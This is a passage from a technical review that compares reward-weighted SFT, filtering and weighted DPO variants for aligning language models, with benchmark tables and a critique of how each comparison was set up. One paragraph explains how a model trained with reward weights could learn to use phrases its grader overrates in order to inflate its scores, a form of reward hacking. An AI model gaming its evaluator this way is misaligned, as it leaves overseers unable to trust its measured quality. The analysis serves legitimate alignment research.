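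Few of these studies repeat their training runs. Only WPO's row has an uncertainty estimate that covers both sides of the comparison over several complete runs. The models are also small, mostly between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Within that range, the gains don't obviously shrink as models grow. EAST's average gain was 1.1 points on the 1-billion-parameter model and 1.2 on the 8-billion-parameter one. These results are weak evidence about models many times larger, which may already write fewer of the bad responses that weights are meant to discount.

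### Weights against a filter

The fairest way to compare weighting with filtering is to use the same score for both. Jiang and colleagues did this with their ratio of losses, and filtering worked much better than weighting. Afzali and colleagues used confidence in preference labels and found that weighting worked better, although their baseline figures are inconsistent.

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) is more relevant to safety, because its method protects a model from harmful examples in its fine-tuning data. The method first drops the examples that are semantically most harmful, then gives more weight to the most representative of the rest. Ordinary SFT gave a harm score of 0.426, where lower is better. Filtering alone reduced this to 0.205, and the paper calls the removal of harmful examples the most direct cause of the improvement. Adding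 the weights gave the best overall result, an average of 0.864, but that average also covers usefulness, so it doesn't show how much the weights themselves improved safety.

This result makes sense for harmful data because giving a harmful response a small weight only delays the model in learning it, as with mislabelled pairs, while filtering removes it. Weighting has a clearer advantage when most of the doubtful examples contain something worth learning.

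The same paper compares two ways of using reference examples. Pulling the model towards safe examples gave a harm score of 0.224, while only pushing it away from harmful ones gave 0.441, slightly worse than ordinary SFT.

### Reward-weighted SFT on helpfulness and harmlessness

Du and colleagues' method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), is the most direct test of whether reward weights make a model more helpful and harmless. Like DRIFT, it is SFT with each response weighted by exp(r/β)/Z(x).

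The two methods differ in how they estimate Z(x). DRIFT averages exp(r/β) over several responses to the same prompt. VAR uses the B responses in the current training batch, most of which answer other prompts:

Ẑ(xᵢ) = (1/B) Σⱼ exp(r(xᵢ,yⱼ)/β) · π_ref(yⱼ|xᵢ)

The reward model scores each response as if it answered prompt xᵢ, and the reference model supplies its probability. This estimate has a serious problem. An answer about eggs is extremely unlikely as a reply to a question about tax, so the terms from other prompts almost vanish. Only the response's own term is left, and the weight becomes

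exp(r(xᵢ,yᵢ)/β) / Ẑ(xᵢ) ≈ B / π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The reward cancels out of the formula as printed, so VAR would mainly give more weight to responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, whether they are good or bad.

The weights would also be enormous for responses of normal length, so the software may well use average token probabilities instead. Even then, most of the reward's influence would disappear. Suppose one of the eight responses in a batch matches and has an average token probability of 0.5, while the other seven each have an average token probability of 0.2 and an exp(r/β) of 1. Raising the matching response's r/β from 2 to 4 should multiply its weight by 7.4, but with this estimate the weight rises only from 11.6 to 15.2.

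Du and colleagues also estimated Z(x) from eight of the reference model's responses to each prompt. This version averaged 68.3 over four tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and reasoning, compared with 68.4 for the original estimate. The exact form of the weights therefore seems to matter little in their experiments.

#### What the reward model found

For the main experiment, Du and colleagues trained ten models on OffsetBias, a preference dataset of 8,500 examples designed to counter six biases of automatic judges, including a preference for long answers. They chose it after finding that, in their first-choice dataset, reward models often scored the rejected response higher than the preferred one. They tested the models on about 8,200 conversations. One group of prompts was meant to provoke harmful answers, and three groups contained requests for advice or assistance. A reward model scored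 the responses.

The table shows the results for six of the models. Each one went through SFT before DPO or VAR.

| Model | Harmless, DPO | Harmless, VAR | Helpful, DPO | Helpful, VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.4 | 60.2 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 63.2 | 69.9 | 70.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.2 | 61.3 | 60.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8 | 65.0 | 62.1 | 68.6 |
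| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 70.2 |

VAR usually does better than DPO, but the tables of reward scores have no row for unweighted SFT alone, so they don't show whether the weights helped. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues trained with VAR on only the highest-rated response to each prompt, which is already a strict filter. They say they used the same responses for SFT, but that results table has no SFT row either.

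The missing comparison matters most for models that start without SFT. VAR trains such a model to imitate good responses, which it must learn before it can act as an assistant, whereas DPO only trains it to prefer one response to another. On the four Llama models, VAR's average lead over DPO across all the prompts was 6.6 points without prior SFT and 1.9 points with it.

DPO's learning rate may also have been too high. Du and colleagues gave both methods the same settings, with learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Zhou and colleagues trained DPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and Li and colleagues at 10⁻⁶. A rate that suits imitation can be too high for DPO, so using the same rate for both is not necessarily fair. Several results fit this explanation. DPO's validation reward fluctuated and tended to decline from early in training. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with its parameters compressed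 to four bits, DPO lowered the average score from 37.3 to 34.0. In the separate experiment, it lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 64.6% to 33.5%.

Du and colleagues also compared VAR with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that generates fresh responses throughout training. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO scored 68.2 and VAR 67.3, but each pass over the data took 174 minutes with GRPO and 42 with VAR. On a Llama model of the same size, VAR scored 61.5 and GRPO, run after SFT, scored 60.3. That GRPO run probably went badly, because DPO reached 69.0 on the same model after SFT.

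#### When the judge also sets the weights

The reward model that graded the responses also set VAR's weights. If it scores a certain phrase too highly, VAR can learn to use that phrase and receive a higher grade for it. DPO learns from the dataset's preference labels, so it is less directly influenced by the grader's biases. The error ranges cover three rounds of evaluation of one trained model by the same reward model, so they don't capture this bias or the variation between training runs.

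As a separate check, GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the preferred answers in the test data, with each pair presented in both orders. This experiment started from Llama models that had already gone through RLHF.

| Model | Harmless, DPO | Harmless, VAR | Helpful, DPO | Helpful, VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.2% | 55.6% | 32.2% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.1% | 63.3% | 63.2% | 77.0% |
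| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 77.7% |

VAR's lead in helpfulness therefore doesn't depend on the reward model that set its weights. The evidence on harmlessness is mixed. On the 3-billion-parameter model, VAR's win rate was nearly 13 percentage points lower than DPO's, a gap of more than three standard errors if the 297 judgements behind each win rate are independent. GPT-4o also used a general template for comparing chat answers, not one written for safety, so it may have rated detailed answers to dangerous questions above brief refusals.

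Response length probably doesn't explain VAR's wins with GPT-4o as the judge. When Du and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT, DPO's responses were about twice as long as VAR's, which stayed close in length to the SFT model's. Automatic judges tend to favour longer answers, so this difference should have helped DPO. Its effect on the reward model's scores is harder to predict, because that model's designers built it to resist the bias and it may penalise padding.

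Du and colleagues' remaining results show why an average over standard tests is a poor substitute for such judgements. After VAR training on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over the four tests rose from 61.8 to 68.4, but its GSM8K score fell from 86.1% to 74.3%. The average rose mainly because the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, jumped from 29.3% to 61.4%. Such a large gain after ordinary chat training suggests that the model learned to present its answers in the expected form.

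On open-ended conversation, neither VAR nor DPO was consistently better. DPO had a slightly higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 8.7% against 8.3%. VAR did better on Arena-Hard, a more difficult set of prompts, at 10.8% against 8.6%.

### Win rates with WPO

Zhou and colleagues' experiments are a cleaner test of the first question, because DPO is exactly WPO without the weights. WPO's formula also has no strength setting to tune. When the training data were other models' responses, WPO's leads on AlpacaEval 2.0 were more than five times their standard errors, estimated from the variation between the five runs. Differences between random seeds are therefore very unlikely to explain them.

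Longer answers account for part of WPO's raw gain. Before the length correction, its lead was 5.1 points for Mistral and 7.0 for Llama, so the correction removes between a fifth and a quarter of the lead.

GPT-4-turbo judged the AlpacaEval comparisons, and it had also chosen the preferred responses in the mixed dataset, which includes some of its own responses. This overlap makes the absolute win rates hard to interpret, but there is no sign that it favoured WPO over DPO. Both methods trained on the same pairs, so GPT-4-turbo's preferences should raise both scores, and WPO's lead was no larger overall with the mixed data than with other models' responses.

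Results on MT-Bench are less consistent. When GPT-4 graded each response separately out of ten, WPO and DPO scored almost the same after training on other models' data (7.37 and 7.36 for Mistral, 8.14 and 8.10 for Llama). When GPT-4 compared the responses directly, WPO won 60.1% of the time for Mistral and 58.1% for Llama, counting a tie as half a win. Zhou and colleagues prefer the direct comparisons because they can detect smaller differences, and because GPT-4's average grade for identical responses can vary by 0.1. The two results are compatible if WPO's responses are often slightly better but rarely better by a whole grade.

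Zhou and colleagues also added the weights to three other preference losses. The length-corrected win rate rose from 25.0% to 29.4% with IPO, from 14.9% to 21.1% with KTO, and from 21.5% to 21.9% with SimPO. The unweighted KTO and SimPO models were versions published by other researchers, so differences in training may explain part of those two gains.

All of these results concern helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues point out that UltraFeedback covers helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction following but not safety, and that they didn't train on multi-turn conversations. A model could win more comparisons on these prompts without getting better at refusing dangerous requests.

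### Weights in safety training

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) applies weights to safety training on a model's own responses. The model first learns from safety and general-task examples that it generated itself, with written reasoning before each answer. It then writes several responses to each prompt, and these become preference pairs.

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* gives separate weights to the reasoning and the final answer in a response. This is possible because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so its implicit reward splits into one part for the reasoning and another for the answer. Separate weights matter when only one part is bad. For example, a model may reason correctly that a request is dangerous and then comply anyway, or refuse for a reason that makes no sense. Ordinary DPO trains the model against the whole rejected response, including the sound part, while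 separate weights can focus most of the training on the part that needs correcting.

The first stage alone made the model significantly safer than models trained with other forms of SFT, while its general performance stayed strong. That improvement comes from the reasoning examples, before any weighting, so it isn't evidence that the weights help. Isolating their effect would require a comparison with ordinary DPO on the same pairs, with the reasoning and the answer counted equally, and a judge that wasn't used to set the weights.
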